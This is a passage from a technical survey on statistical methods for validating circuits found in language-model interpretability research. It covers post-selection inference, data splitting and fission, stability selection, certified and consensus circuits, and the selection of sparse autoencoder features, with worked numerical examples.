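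[Φ(V⁺/s) − Φ(x/s)] / [Φ(V⁺/s) − Φ(V⁻/s)],

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Curved boundaries would spoil this result, because the allowed values of η·y could form many separate intervals with no general formula for their ends.

An example with two edges shows why the covariances matter. A search keeps the edge with the higher score, and edges A and B score 3.0 and 2.5 standard errors. If the scores are independent, the lower limit V⁻ is 2.5 and A's p-value is 0.00135/0.00621 = 0.22. If their correlation is 0.8, a lower score for A would have come with a lower score for B, so the search would still have kept A at a much lower score. V⁻ is then (2.5 − 0.8 × 3.0)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, and the p-value is 0.004.

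Tibshirani and colleagues applied their test to data on 67 men who had surgery for prostate cancer. These are the p-values for the first four predictors to enter the model:

| Predictor | Ordinary p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Log cancer volume | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Log prostate weight | 0.000 | 0.027 |
| Seminal vesicle invasion | 0.019 | 0.184 |
| Log benign enlargement | 0.021 | 0.172 |

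All four look significant in the ordinary tests, but only two remain so after the adjustment.

### Conditional tests for edge scores

No published work appears to apply conditional inference to a circuit search. But the existing theory needs little change for methods that rank edges by average score. The scores take the place of y, and their averages over many independent prompts are roughly normal.

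When a search keeps the k highest-scoring edges, every selected edge has a higher score than every rejected one. For 320 edges out of 32,000, that gives about 10.1 million linear inequalities, each of which takes a few arithmetic operations to check. Selection by absolute score can also be written as linear inequalities if the test conditions on the signs of the scores. The same is true of the greedy construction of Hanna and colleagues, because each step only compares absolute scores. Testing one edge requires the covariance of its score with every other edge's score, which the researcher can estimate from the scores on individual prompts. The p-values would be approximate because the covariances are estimates and the average scores are only roughly normal.

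The selection event also has to include the researcher's choices. *Inferactive data analysis* (Bi, Markovic and colleagues, 2017) argues that analysts should condition on the result of every query they ran on the data before choosing a hypothesis. More exploration means more conditioning, which leaves less information for the test. A researcher who compared EAP circuits under two metrics and five sizes would need inequalities for those comparisons too, but could not write any for an unrecorded look at a plot.

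### What ACDC would need

Single-pass backward elimination, ACDC's counterpart in regression, satisfies the lemma's conditions. If the error variance is known, the procedure removes a predictor when doing so raises the RSS by less than a fixed amount. This happens exactly when the predictor's estimated coefficient lies between two fixed limits, and each limit gives a linear inequality in y.

Selective inference looks much harder for ACDC. Each of its 32,923 decisions on Conmy and colleagues' graph depends on all the earlier removals and on a KL divergence. The divergence is a nonlinear function of the activations, so the set of activations that lead to a given circuit is not a polyhedron.

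The chain is simpler if the KL rises are treated as the data. Let Dₜ be the average rise over the prompts at step t, measured on the working graph that the actual run had reached by then. Another sample leads to the same run exactly when Dₜ is below τ at every step where ACDC removed an edge and at least τ at every step where it kept one. These conditions are linear in the averages. A researcher could save the rise for each prompt at each step, about 6.6 million numbers for 200 prompts, and use the lemma to test the average rise for a kept edge.

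This idea follows from the published algorithm but is untested, and there are good reasons to doubt it would work well. The normal approximation would have to hold for nearly 33,000 averages at once, many of which are exactly zero. It would also have to be accurate for a very unlikely event. If 100 of the search's decisions were independent coin flips, the chance of repeating them all would be about 1 in 10³⁰, and even a tiny error in the approximation could be far larger than that.

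Close decisions would also leave the test little information. Suppose the average rise for a removed edge is 0.1 standard errors below the threshold and has a correlation of 0.5 with the average under test. The tested average could then increase by only 0.2 standard errors before the decision to remove that edge changed. With hundreds of close decisions, V⁻ and V⁺ would be almost equal, and the interval for the true effect would be extremely wide.

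Simulation is no easier. A researcher could draw new prompts, rerun ACDC and keep only the runs that returned the same circuit. But Bhaskar and colleagues needed 5.2 hours for one run on 200 prompts. At that rate, 1,000 runs would take about 217 days, and perhaps none would return the same circuit.

### Saliency maps and adaptive searches

The closest working method for neural networks tests regions found by saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) tests whether the highlighted region of a brain scan differs in average brightness from the same region of a healthy person's scan. The highlighted region depends on the scan's values, so an ordinary test exaggerates the difference. The paper's test conditions on the event that the network highlights exactly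 that region. On a scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the conditional one was 0.43. On a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00.

The randomness in this test is normally distributed noise in the pixels of a single image, and the conclusion is about that image. A circuit test would need to account for randomness in the choice of prompts, and its conclusion would be about part of the network.

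*Post-ADC Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) covers a long adaptive search, which makes it closer to ACDC. The search uses earlier results to decide where to measure next, and the analyst then selects the best measurements. The method treats this whole process as one selection event and gives exact p-values if the noise is normal and a sequence of piecewise-linear operations can reproduce every step. One of its targets is the true average of the n highest measurements, which resembles the average effect of the n highest-scoring edges. A long search therefore does not in itself prevent exact inference, but a transformer's softmax and KL divergence are not piecewise linear, as the method requires.

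### Splitting the data and adding noise

Data splitting avoids these calculations. The analyst searches one part of the data and runs ordinary tests on the other. If the parts are independent, the search result does not depend on the second part, so the p-values are valid however complicated or informal the search was. Data splitting therefore suits ACDC, Edge Pruning and circuits that a researcher adjusted by hand.

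Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a diabetes dataset from which the lasso had selected four predictors. Splitting the data in half made the intervals about 1.41 times as wide as ordinary ones, and Berk and colleagues' method made them 1.36 times as wide. For the strong predictors, the conditional intervals were almost the same as the ordinary ones. One predictor was significant under the ordinary interval but not under any of the corrected ones.

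An analyst can add noise to all the observations instead of dividing them. In *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, Rasines and Young (2021) take a normal measurement Y and generate noise W. In the version that shares the information equally, they use U = Y + W for the search and V = Y − W for the test. If W has the same variance as Y, the covariance of U and V is Var(Y) − Var(W) = 0, so they are independent. For example, with a noise draw of 0.003, a score of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.005 becomes 0.023 for the search and 0.017 for the test, each with a standard error of about 0.007. Rasines and Young prove that in linear regression with known variance, this method gives shorter intervals on average than the corresponding random data split.

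*Data fission* (2021) extends the same idea to other distributions. Neufeld and colleagues call the method "data thinning" when the two parts are independent, and use "data fission" only when the parts are dependent and the test has to account for that dependence.

For circuits, adding noise could help a researcher who has only a few templates and wants to use all of them in both the search and the test. It works with methods that rank average scores, but not with ACDC, which needs prompts rather than noisy scores. It also requires the right covariance, as *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) stresses. If the researcher underestimated the standard error in the example by 20%, U and V would have a correlation of 0.22, and some of the selection bias would reach the test. Neufeld and colleagues saw a similar problem in gene data that should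 have contained no real differences, as the p-values were still somewhat too small after thinning.

In data carving, the analyst selects with part of the data, then tests with all of it, conditional on the selection. This is more powerful than splitting because the test uses some of the information that splitting discards, but the analyst must again describe the selection event. A related method searches a slightly noisy copy of the data and conditions on the result, which avoids the extremely wide intervals that conditioning can otherwise produce. Applying it to ACDC still requires a description of the selection event.

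### A splitting protocol for circuits

Splitting the data is less of a drawback for circuit researchers than for most statisticians, because they can usually generate more prompts. But the two halves should be independent, and a random split would put the same templates in both. Two IOI prompts from the same template share their grammar and most of their words, so a circuit that depends on a quirk of that template will do well on both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing circuits on held-out families of prompts, along with removal tests and controls that patch unrelated states.

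A protocol that follows this advice could work as follows:

1. Define the population of templates, the corruption, the metric and the replacement activations that the final claim will cover.
2. Assign whole templates at random to a search set and a test set, keeping each prompt with its corrupted partner. If the claim covers new names or nouns, divide those as well.
3. Search freely on the search set, trying as many methods, thresholds and circuit sizes as necessary.
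4. Before opening the test set, write down one circuit, one main claim and the test for it.
5. Run the test once. Average the results within each template, then calculate the interval from the template averages.
6. When testing several edges, correct for the number of tests.
7. Report the result even if it is disappointing, and use new templates to test any revised circuit.

Suppose there are 30 templates, as in the harder version of IOI that Bhaskar and colleagues used, and the test set has 15 of them with 100 prompts each. Suppose also that the circuit's KL divergence averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template. This correlation multiplies the variance of the overall average by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 1,500 prompts estimate the average about as precisely as 138 independent prompts would. Adding more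 prompts per template could not raise that number above 150.

The 95% upper limit for the average divergence is 0.24, calculated from the 15 template averages, whose standard deviation is about 0.083. Treating the prompts as independent would incorrectly give 0.21. The researcher could claim, with 95% confidence, that this circuit's divergence averages at most 0.24 over templates from the stated population, with the stated corruption and replacement activations. The researcher could use the same data for one of the tests for fixed circuits, such as a comparison with random circuits, if they had chosen that test in advance.

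That claim does not imply that every edge is necessary, that no smaller circuit would suffice, or that another search would find the same edges. It also does not show that the model uses one mechanism for every prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran existing methods on data that mixed two tasks with distinct mechanisms, and the methods returned a single circuit that combined them. Results for each template can reveal some of this variation, provided the researcher doesn't then pick the best templates.

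The templates also have to come from the population the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. If one researcher wrote all 30 templates, the interval applies to templates that person might write, and perhaps not to ordinary text. Greater-Than has a single template, so a researcher could divide its nouns into two groups instead, but the result would apply only to that sentence form.

### What splitting costs

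Splitting the data reduces power. Suppose a researcher had chosen an edge in advance, and its true effect was 2.8 standard errors from zero on all the data. A 5% test on all the data would detect the effect 80% of the time, but the same test on half the data would detect it only 51% of the time. The researcher can solve this by generating more prompts if the claim is about a single template, but has to write more templates if the claim is about many.

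Splitting also leaves less data for the search, though Edge Pruning's good results with only 200 prompts suggest that this may matter less. Stronger effects also need less correction. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, ordinary 90% intervals for the winner of a contest contained its true mean less than 1% of the time when there was no signal, but 89% of the time when the signal was strong. For edges whose effects are 20 standard errors from zero, a split mainly protects against bias from the choice of templates and settings.

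Another objection is that the result depends on the split. Two researchers who divide the same templates differently may find different circuits and so test different claims. Rasines and Young accept this concern as valid but point out that selection on the full data also involves arbitrary choices, such as which method to use. Measuring stability, meaning how often an edge reappears across splits, requires more than one split.

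This dependence also lets researchers cheat by trying several splits and reporting the best, which raises the false positive rate just as choosing the best of several circuits does. Choosing the random seed before the search and reporting it prevents this.

A researcher can also validly combine the results of many splits by reporting twice the median p-value. For this to fall below 0.05, at least half the p-values have to be below 0.025. If the hypothesis of no effect is true, the expected share below 0.025 is at most 2.5%, so the share can reach half no more than 5% of the time. The rule requires every split to test the same hypothesis, such as "this edge has no average effect in the full network", with a p-value of 1 for any split whose search leaves the edge out. It therefore can't be used to test "the selected circuit is faithful" if each split selects a different circuit.

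### The effect under test

Even with valid p-values, the researcher must still decide which effect to test. Berk and colleagues define a coefficient only within the selected model. In their view, the full regression has no special status, and the coefficients of excluded predictors are undefined rather than zero. This view suits a regression that only describes associations, which they distinguish from one meant to represent the process that generated the data.

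A circuit is a claim about such a process. The full network is known, and the edges excluded from the circuit still carry activations. An edge can therefore have different effects depending on whether the rest of the network is intact or everything outside the circuit is patched. If both inputs to an OR gate are 1 and the circuit contains only one of them, removing that input changes nothing in the full network but changes the circuit's output from 1 to 0. A p-value for either effect could be valid, but the two would lead to opposite conclusions about the edge.

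*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) raises a related problem. Researchers measure a patching effect at one place in the network and then use it to describe the rest of the circuit, which single-site patching cannot justify in general. For instance, an EAP-IG score estimates an edge's effect in the full network, so testing that score doesn't show that the edge matters inside the finished circuit.

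The full-network effect stays the same whatever the search selects, so researchers can test the same hypothesis on different splits and compare results even if their circuits differ. The effect within the circuit is the right one for deciding whether the circuit contains unnecessary edges, but it changes whenever the circuit does. A researcher who removes an edge after seeing the test results changes the hypotheses for all the remaining edges and needs new templates to test them.

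## Stability selection and other voting methods

Rerunning a search on many splits of the prompts produces many circuits, which a researcher then has to combine into one. The obvious way is to vote, by counting how often each edge appears and keeping the frequent ones. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* reports that statisticians have used such inclusion frequencies since the mid-1980s to judge how stable a selected model is. Later work added a limit on how many false selections a vote should produce.

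### Stability selection

That limit comes from Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*. Applied to circuits, their method would work as follows:

1. Draw half of the prompts at random, without repeats.
2. Run the search on that half and record which edges it keeps.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Calculate each edge's inclusion frequency.
5. Keep every edge whose frequency is at least t, which is usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

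Step 2 works with any search. If the search has a setting, such as ACDC's threshold, the researcher can try several values on each half and use each edge's highest frequency across those values.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrated the method with 115 measurements of vitamin production in a bacterium and the activity of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the data for all but six genes, which destroyed any connection between the shuffled genes and the vitamin. When they ran the lasso once, only three of the six unshuffled genes stood out from the noise. At least four stood out when they used inclusion frequencies, and all six did when they also varied the lasso's penalty at random for each gene.

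They also tested a greedy search, orthogonal matching pursuit, which is a kind of forward selection. Across 64 simulated settings for the lasso and the greedy search, they measured how often each method recovered a given share of the relevant variables with no false ones. Voting did at least as well as the original method in nearly every setting, and often much better, but it made little difference when the predictors were independent of each other.

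### The limit on false selections

Let p be the number of candidates, q the average number selected per run, and V the number of false ones that pass the vote. Under two assumptions,

expected V ≤ q² / (p(2t − 1)).

For 32,000 edges, 400 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 160,000 / (32,000 × 0.8) = 6.25.

The proof pairs each random half of the prompts with the other half. In the example, a false edge has at most a 400/32,000 = 1.25% chance of being selected in one half. The two halves share no prompts, so its chance of being selected in both is at most 0.0156%. An edge with a frequency of 0.9 is missing from 10% of the halves. Those halves belong to at most 20% of the pairs, so the edge is selected in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. A false edge is selected in both halves of at most 0.0156% of pairs on average, so its chance of reaching 80% is at most 0.0156%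 / 0.8, or 0.0195%. With 32,000 edges, the expected number of false edges is therefore at most 6.25.

How useful this limit is depends on how many edges pass. The frequencies add up to 400, so at most 444 edges can reach 0.9. Six false edges would matter little in a circuit of 300, but would be almost a third of a circuit of 20. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the limit to 25. The limit also grows with the square of q, so it works best for small circuits. At a threshold of 0.9, it is 1 if each run keeps 160 edges and 400 if each run keeps 3,200, a tenth of the graph.

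The proof assumes, plausibly, that the search is no worse than random guessing. It also assumes that the false candidates are exchangeable, so swapping their labels would not change the probabilities of selection. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that this second assumption is stronger than one would like. It probably did not hold for the two real sets of predictors on which they tested the limit, but the number of false selections still stayed close to their target.

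### Shah and Samworth's weaker assumptions

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions. For each random split, they run the search on both halves, which they call a complementary pair. Their result holds for any number of pairs, even one. In exchange, the limit covers only the selection of candidates that the search would rarely select from half the data, rather than every false selection.

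For any cutoff θ, consider the candidates that the search selects from half the data with probability at most θ. The expected number of these that pass the vote is at most θ/(2t − 1) times the number that a single run selects. Setting θ to q/p gives the same bound of 6.25 as before, but the bound now applies to edges that the search would select at most 1.25% of the time. For edges that it selects up to 40% of the time, the vote is guaranteed only to halve the expected number that pass, and above 80% it guarantees no reduction.

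Shah and Samworth also derived a tighter limit by making an assumption about how often both halves of a pair select the same candidate. If the distribution of that share has a single peak for each candidate, as in their simulations, the limit in the example drops from 6.25 to about 2.2 with 50 pairs. They give a similar limit for important candidates that the vote misses, but it applies only to thresholds below 0.5, so at 0.9 there is no guaranteed limit on how many important edges the vote discards.

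### Do circuit edges meet the assumptions?

Edges in a transformer are not exchangeable, partly because the scores of edges from the same head tend to rise and fall together. Greedy construction can select an edge into the logits immediately, but it can select an edge between early layers only after selecting a path from there to the output. ACDC also treats edges differently, because it tests them in a fixed order. Shah and Samworth's version, which does not assume exchangeability, is therefore the better choice.

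Both versions assume independent observations, so the random halves should consist of whole templates, as in data splitting. The researcher also has to define a false edge. Shah and Samworth avoid this by counting rarely selected candidates instead, but a rarely selected edge may still be important.

The limit is also very conservative in simple cases. In the imaginary graph of 32,000 independent edges with no effect, a run that keeps the 400 largest scores keeps those more than about 2.5 standard errors from zero on its half of the prompts. To pass in 90% of runs, an edge must be about 4.8 standard errors from zero on the full set of prompts, and the expected number of such edges is about 0.05. A Bonferroni correction has almost the same cutoff. For a method that ranks independent average scores, voting therefore does little more than make the cutoff stricter, which is consistent with the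 lack of improvement with independent predictors.

Voting should help more with a search like ACDC, where one close decision can change many later ones. But 100 runs on halves of a 200-prompt dataset would take about 11 days at the speed Bhaskar and colleagues measured.

### CIRCUS: a vote over pruning settings

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps the data fixed and varies the researcher's choices. It builds one attribution graph for a single prompt, prunes that graph under several settings, and keeps only the edges that survive every setting. Each setting has one cumulative-influence cutoff for nodes and another for edges.

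The settings need to be chosen carefully, because voting adds nothing when the circuits are nested. Suppose the node and edge cutoffs are 0.6 and 0.95 in one setting, 0.8 and 0.98 in another, and 0.9 and 0.99 in a third. Each circuit then contains the one before it, so the edges common to all three are those of the smallest circuit. This happened on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B. Parekh's solution is to cross the cutoffs. For example, a setting of 0.6 and 0.99 keeps few nodes but many of their edges, while 0.9 and 0.95 does the opposite. With nine such settings, the consensus was identical to one of the single circuits on only 8 of the 50 prompts, and on none of the 20 prompts for Llama-3.2-1B.

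The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that survived at least one setting. In a patching test on 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with those from a prompt that had a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards the other answer as patching all the surviving nodes. Patching the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far, and patching nodes matched on influence moved it about 5% as far. The consensus circuits therefore contained nodes that matter causally.

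Other results are weaker. Parekh's main measure is influence retained, which is the total absolute weight of a circuit's edges divided by that of all edges in the graph. The consensus retained 81% on average for Gemma, but it beat a random selection of equally many surviving edges on only 37 of 50 prompts. Under that definition, a random fortieth of the edges should retain about a fortieth of their weight and almost never come close to the consensus, so the experiment may have measured something else.

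The best single setting for each prompt also beat the consensus on 44 of 50 prompts for Gemma and 14 of 20 for Llama. The gap was small, at most 0.02 in influence retained. Parekh argues that nobody could know the best setting in advance, but a researcher could calculate influence retained from the graph itself for all nine circuits and choose the highest. A better argument for the consensus is that it doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting.

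Parekh states that the method has no error guarantee because its settings are a fixed list, not random samples. An edge's frequency mostly reflects how far its influence lies above the cutoffs. Edges that survived all 25 settings had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one. Because each graph covers one prompt, a frequency of 100% does not indicate whether the edge would appear for another prompt.

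### Certified Circuits: deleting prompts at random

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) votes over random subsets of the prompts and offers a guarantee about stability, not about false selections. Each of 1,000 runs deletes every prompt independently with probability d and searches on the rest. The method certifies an edge as "in" if its probability of inclusion is above a threshold τ, and as "out" if its probability of exclusion is above τ. Otherwise it abstains, and the edge stays out of the circuit. A statistical correction gives 99.9% confidence that all these decisions are correct.

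The guarantee allows someone to add, remove or replace up to r prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down.

With τ = 0.9 and d = 0.95, this is log 0.6 / log 0.95 = 9.96, so r is 9. The formula comes from bounding how far r changed prompts can shift an edge's inclusion probability. A random deletion removes all r of them with probability dʳ, and the remaining prompts then have the same distribution as before the change, so the shift is at most 1 − dʳ. A probability that started above τ stays above 0.5 as long as τ − (1 − dʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula.

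This argument shows only that the edge stays in a majority of runs. Anani and colleagues also claim that the certified decision itself stays the same, but their proof doesn't establish this. Their vision experiments use τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, which gives r = 1. One changed image could lower an edge's probability from 0.96 to 0.56. The edge would still be in most runs, but the method would abstain and drop it. To guarantee that an edge stays above τ, its probability has to start above τ + 1 − dʳ, which is impossible with these settings. With τ = 0.95 and d = 0.99, the formula gives 59 changes, but even an edge found in every run is guaranteed to stay certified for only five.

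Anani and colleagues used EAP-IG as the search on GPT-2 Small and measured how often the circuit's top prediction was correct. For each method, they report the highest accuracy at any circuit size and the size at which it occurred. The altered prompts contain distracting extra text.

| Task and test prompts | Accuracy, EAP-IG | Accuracy, certified | Edges kept, EAP-IG | Edges kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
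| IOI, same kind | 100% | 100% | 30% | 12.9% |
| Harder IOI, same kind | 100% | 100% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Greater-Than, same kind | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1.0% |
| IOI, altered | 99% | 100% | 80% | 48.7% |
| Harder IOI, altered | 85% | 91% | 30% | 29.7% |
| Greater-Than, altered | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.8% |

The certified circuits were smaller in every case, but the comparison favours them. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and d for each task and reported the most accurate, breaking ties by choosing the smallest circuit. EAP-IG had no equivalent settings to tune, and its circuit sizes are round percentages, which suggests that they tested only widely spaced sizes. The one clear difference in accuracy, 91% against 85%, is six of 100 test prompts.

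The largest values of r also have a drawback. With 100 prompts per circuit, a run at d = 0.99 keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of runs keep none. How the program treats those empty runs could determine which edges pass. Among the remaining runs, a certified edge is essentially one that the search selects for almost any single prompt. This may work well for finding a common core, but if a task has two groups of templates with different circuits, as Wu and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement, the method would discard most of both circuits.

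The improvements were larger in vision. In the image classifier ResNet-101, certified circuits for single ImageNet classes reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while uncertified circuits reached 83% with 70%. On a set of deliberately difficult images, certification raised accuracy from 60% to 94%. The full model scored much lower than the certified circuits, with 78% on ordinary images and 7% on the difficult ones. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always predicted that class would score 100%. High accuracy on this test is therefore poor evidence that a circuit reproduces the model. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, certification changed the best accuracy by no more than about two percentage points.

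A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did better than a single run on the vision tests but clearly worse than the certified circuits, so the high threshold improved the results beyond what averaging achieved. The full procedure took only 2.4 seconds because the program calculated each image's scores once and reused them. It took about 17 minutes when the program repeated every search. ACDC can't reuse scores this way because its tests depend on earlier removals.

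### A bootstrap filter for edge scores

Nikankin and colleagues use resampling before they build the circuit, to filter out edges whose scores change sign between samples (9.1% of edges in GPT-2 Small on IOI). They draw ten bootstrap datasets, calculate every EAP-IG score on each, and form the interval

mean ± 1.96 · σ/√10,

where σ is the standard deviation of the edge's ten scores. An edge stays if the whole interval is on the right side of a fixed cutoff, and its mean becomes its new score.

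This interval is too narrow to be a 95% interval for the edge's true average. Each bootstrap score is already an average over a full-sized dataset, so σ estimates the standard error. Dividing σ by √10 gives only the error from using ten runs to estimate the average of all possible bootstrap runs. Using 1,000 runs would shrink the interval almost to a point without adding any prompts.

Suppose the mean score is 0.010 and σ is 0.008. The filter's interval runs from 0.005 to 0.015, so the edge passes a cutoff of zero. It would fail if the interval extended 1.96σ on each side, because the range would then be −0.006 to 0.026. At that cutoff, roughly 55% of edges with no average effect would pass the filter, instead of the expected 5%. The filter can still remove the least consistent edges, but its "95%" shouldn't be taken literally.

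The filter had opposite effects on MIB's two measures. These are the validation results with greedy construction, where lower CMD and higher CPR are better:

| Model and task | CMD, no filter | CMD, filter | CPR, no filter | CPR, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 0.041 | 0.097 | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.025 | 0.285 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.056 | 0.035 | 5.44 | 5.61 |
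| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.140 | 0.326 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.123 | 0.091 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.042 | 0.049 | 1.92 | 1.98 |

CPR improved in all six cases, but CMD got worse in four, in one by a factor of eleven. The filter helped find edges that push towards the right answer, but often made the circuit match the model less closely. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used it only in their CPR entry, which combined it with integer programming and beat the greedy baseline in four of six cases on the public test prompts. More resampling didn't reliably help. For Qwen-2.5 on MCQA, CPR fell from 1.39 with five bootstrap datasets to 1.08 with fifteen.

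### Combining different search methods

A vote can also combine methods. Mondorf and colleagues tried two ways in the same competition. A parallel ensemble takes the average, minimum or maximum of the scores that several methods give each edge. The minimum is the closest to a strict consensus, since an edge ranks high only if every method scores it highly. A sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, which then adjusts the masks together. Both improved the benchmark results, and the best entry was a parallel ensemble that included the sequential one.

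Averaging can cancel errors that differ between methods, but not errors they share. EAP and EAP-IG both rely on gradients, for example, so their agreement about an edge is weaker evidence than agreement between EAP-IG and direct patching.

### When redundant edges split the vote

The main objection to voting is that it can discard an important edge because another edge can do the same job. If half the runs keep edge A and the other half keep edge B, a threshold of 90% of runs removes both.

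This problem has been proven to occur in regression. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, analysed a response that depends strongly on a hidden variable and less strongly on an observed one. Two nearly perfect copies of the hidden variable are also observed. As the sample grows, the lasso first selects one of the two copies, each with equal probability, and then selects the weaker variable. Each copy's inclusion frequency approaches 1/2 while the weaker variable's approaches 1, so voting wrongly ranks the weaker variable first. In a simulation with ten copies, many weak variables had higher inclusion frequencies than the copies, and the models chosen by voting predicted worse than the lasso's at most model sizes.

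For circuits, the risk of vote splitting depends on the search method. With a perfect OR gate, ACDC splits the vote only if the testing order varies between runs. EAP-IG gives both inputs similar scores and tends to keep or drop them together. Edge Pruning penalizes circuit size, as the lasso penalizes coefficients, so random differences between training runs could make it keep one input in some runs and the other input in others. These are deductions from how the methods work, and neither Parekh nor Anani and colleagues tested for vote splitting.

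Whole routes can split the vote too. If half the runs return input → A → B → logits and the other half return input → C → D → logits, every run has found a complete circuit, but no edge appears in more than 50% of runs, so a high threshold returns nothing. Chen, Jin and colleagues found many different subgraphs for IOI, so this problem could arise in practice, although their training deliberately pushed the subgraphs apart.

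The frequency with which two edges appear together can help identify substitutes. If two edges each appear in half of the runs and are unrelated, they should appear together in about a quarter of the runs. If every run instead contains exactly one of them, they are probably substitutes. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* describes regression procedures that account for such dependencies.

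Another solution is to vote on groups. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggested counting how often a search selects at least one member of a group, and Faletto and Bien built their method on this idea. In the earlier example of a ten-input OR gate, a majority vote would discard every input, but the group would appear in all of ACDC's runs.

Faletto and Bien prove that Shah and Samworth's limit also holds for groups of variables. However, large groups are easier to select by chance. Suppose the researcher divides 32,000 edges into 3,200 groups of ten, and a run selects edges from 200 groups on average. At a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 200² / (3,200 × 0.8) = 15.6 groups, compared with 6.25 edges in the original example.

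The researcher has to define the groups without looking at the votes, or the grouping becomes another choice fitted to the data. One option is to use a separate set of prompts to find heads that back each other up, for instance with conditional co-ablation, and then group the edges that run from those heads to the same receiving node. A group that passes the vote contains at least one useful edge, but some of its edges may not be useful. A researcher who wants a small circuit could keep one edge from the group and check the circuit's faithfulness, but should test all of them if the goal is to disable the behaviour.

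### Why a stable edge can still be wrong

Voting removes errors that vary between runs, but it keeps errors that every run repeats, and these look perfectly stable. More votes would not correct EAP's zero scores for edges with a zero gradient, the side effects of a poorly chosen corrupted prompt, or the tie-breaking that Sheng and Fu found.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed a similar problem in regression by simulating a response that depends on x₁ and x₂ but not on x₃, which is correlated with both. When the correlations exceeded 0.5, the lasso always included x₃, so ordinary subsampling would not remove it. Varying the penalties at random made the lasso select x₃ much less often, while it still selected x₁ and x₂ nearly 100% of the time. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) instead adds random noise to the predictors at several levels and averages the selection frequencies. The equivalent for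 circuits would be to vary the corruption, the replacement activations or the testing order as well as the prompts, so that an edge has to survive changes in the method too.

Voting can also fail to remove chance errors, because all the resampled datasets come from the same original prompts. Suppose an edge's true average score is exactly at the cutoff, so a search on new prompts would select it half the time. In one original dataset out of ten, its score will by chance be at least 1.28 standard errors above the cutoff. Searches on bootstrap samples from that dataset will then select the edge at least 90% of the time, and drawing more samples won't correct the error.

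Significance tests inside each run can add false positives when the run uses a bootstrap sample. Such a sample contains the sampling error of the original data plus the error from resampling, so an ordinary 5% test on it rejects a true hypothesis of no effect about 17% of the time. *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* (Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix, 2014) warns about this inflation, among other problems.

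Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, found a further bias in penalised regression by simulating ridge regression with 200 observations and 20, 100 or 200 predictors. Bootstrap intervals contained the true coefficients too rarely, and increasingly so with more predictors, because resampling added its own bias to that of the penalty. The lasso did even worse. The bias also depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Although these experiments tested intervals rather than inclusion frequencies, a vote over bootstrap runs of a penalised search could have the same bias. Circuit methods that penalise size, such as Edge Pruning, might be affected, though nobody appears to have tested this. Simple averages of EAP scores have no penalty and should avoid this bias.

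In Parekh's analysis with three pruning settings, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of removing it was only 0.29, a rough measure of how closely stability and importance agree in practice. A voted circuit therefore needs the same tests as any other, on templates left out of every run. It may be a set of edges that no single run returned, and it may not even contain a path from the input to the logits.

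## Choosing sparse autoencoder features

Voting assumes that every run chooses from the same components. That assumption can fail when a circuit's nodes are features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector h, an SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The vector z holds one activation for each feature, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. Dictionaries often have tens of thousands of features, so finding the few that represent a concept or drive a behaviour is the same problem as choosing from too many predictors.

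### Ranking, probing and greedy addition

The quickest method ranks features by mean difference, which is a feature's average activation on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it. Like marginal screening, it scores each feature separately. A researcher can instead rank features by attribution, the same gradient-based estimate that EAP makes for edges.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations, and a k-sparse probe uses at most k of them. Finding the best set of k is NP-hard, so researchers use approximate methods. Forward selection would need about 164,000 fits to choose ten features from 16,384. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) fits logistic regression with a lasso penalty. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding concepts in image models, adds features in a fixed order. It keeps the smallest number whose probe is at least 95% as accurate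 as one that uses every feature, up to a limit of 64. It finds this number by binary search, which assumes that accuracy never falls as features are added.

Many pipelines combine several steps. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) screens features by mean difference, then fits penalised regressions. It ranks the features by their median position across the fits, because the coefficients depend on how many features are in the regression. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) keeps the 300 features whose activation frequency differs most between task and neutral prompts. It then steers the model with each feature by forcing it to a set strength, and discards those that barely change the output.

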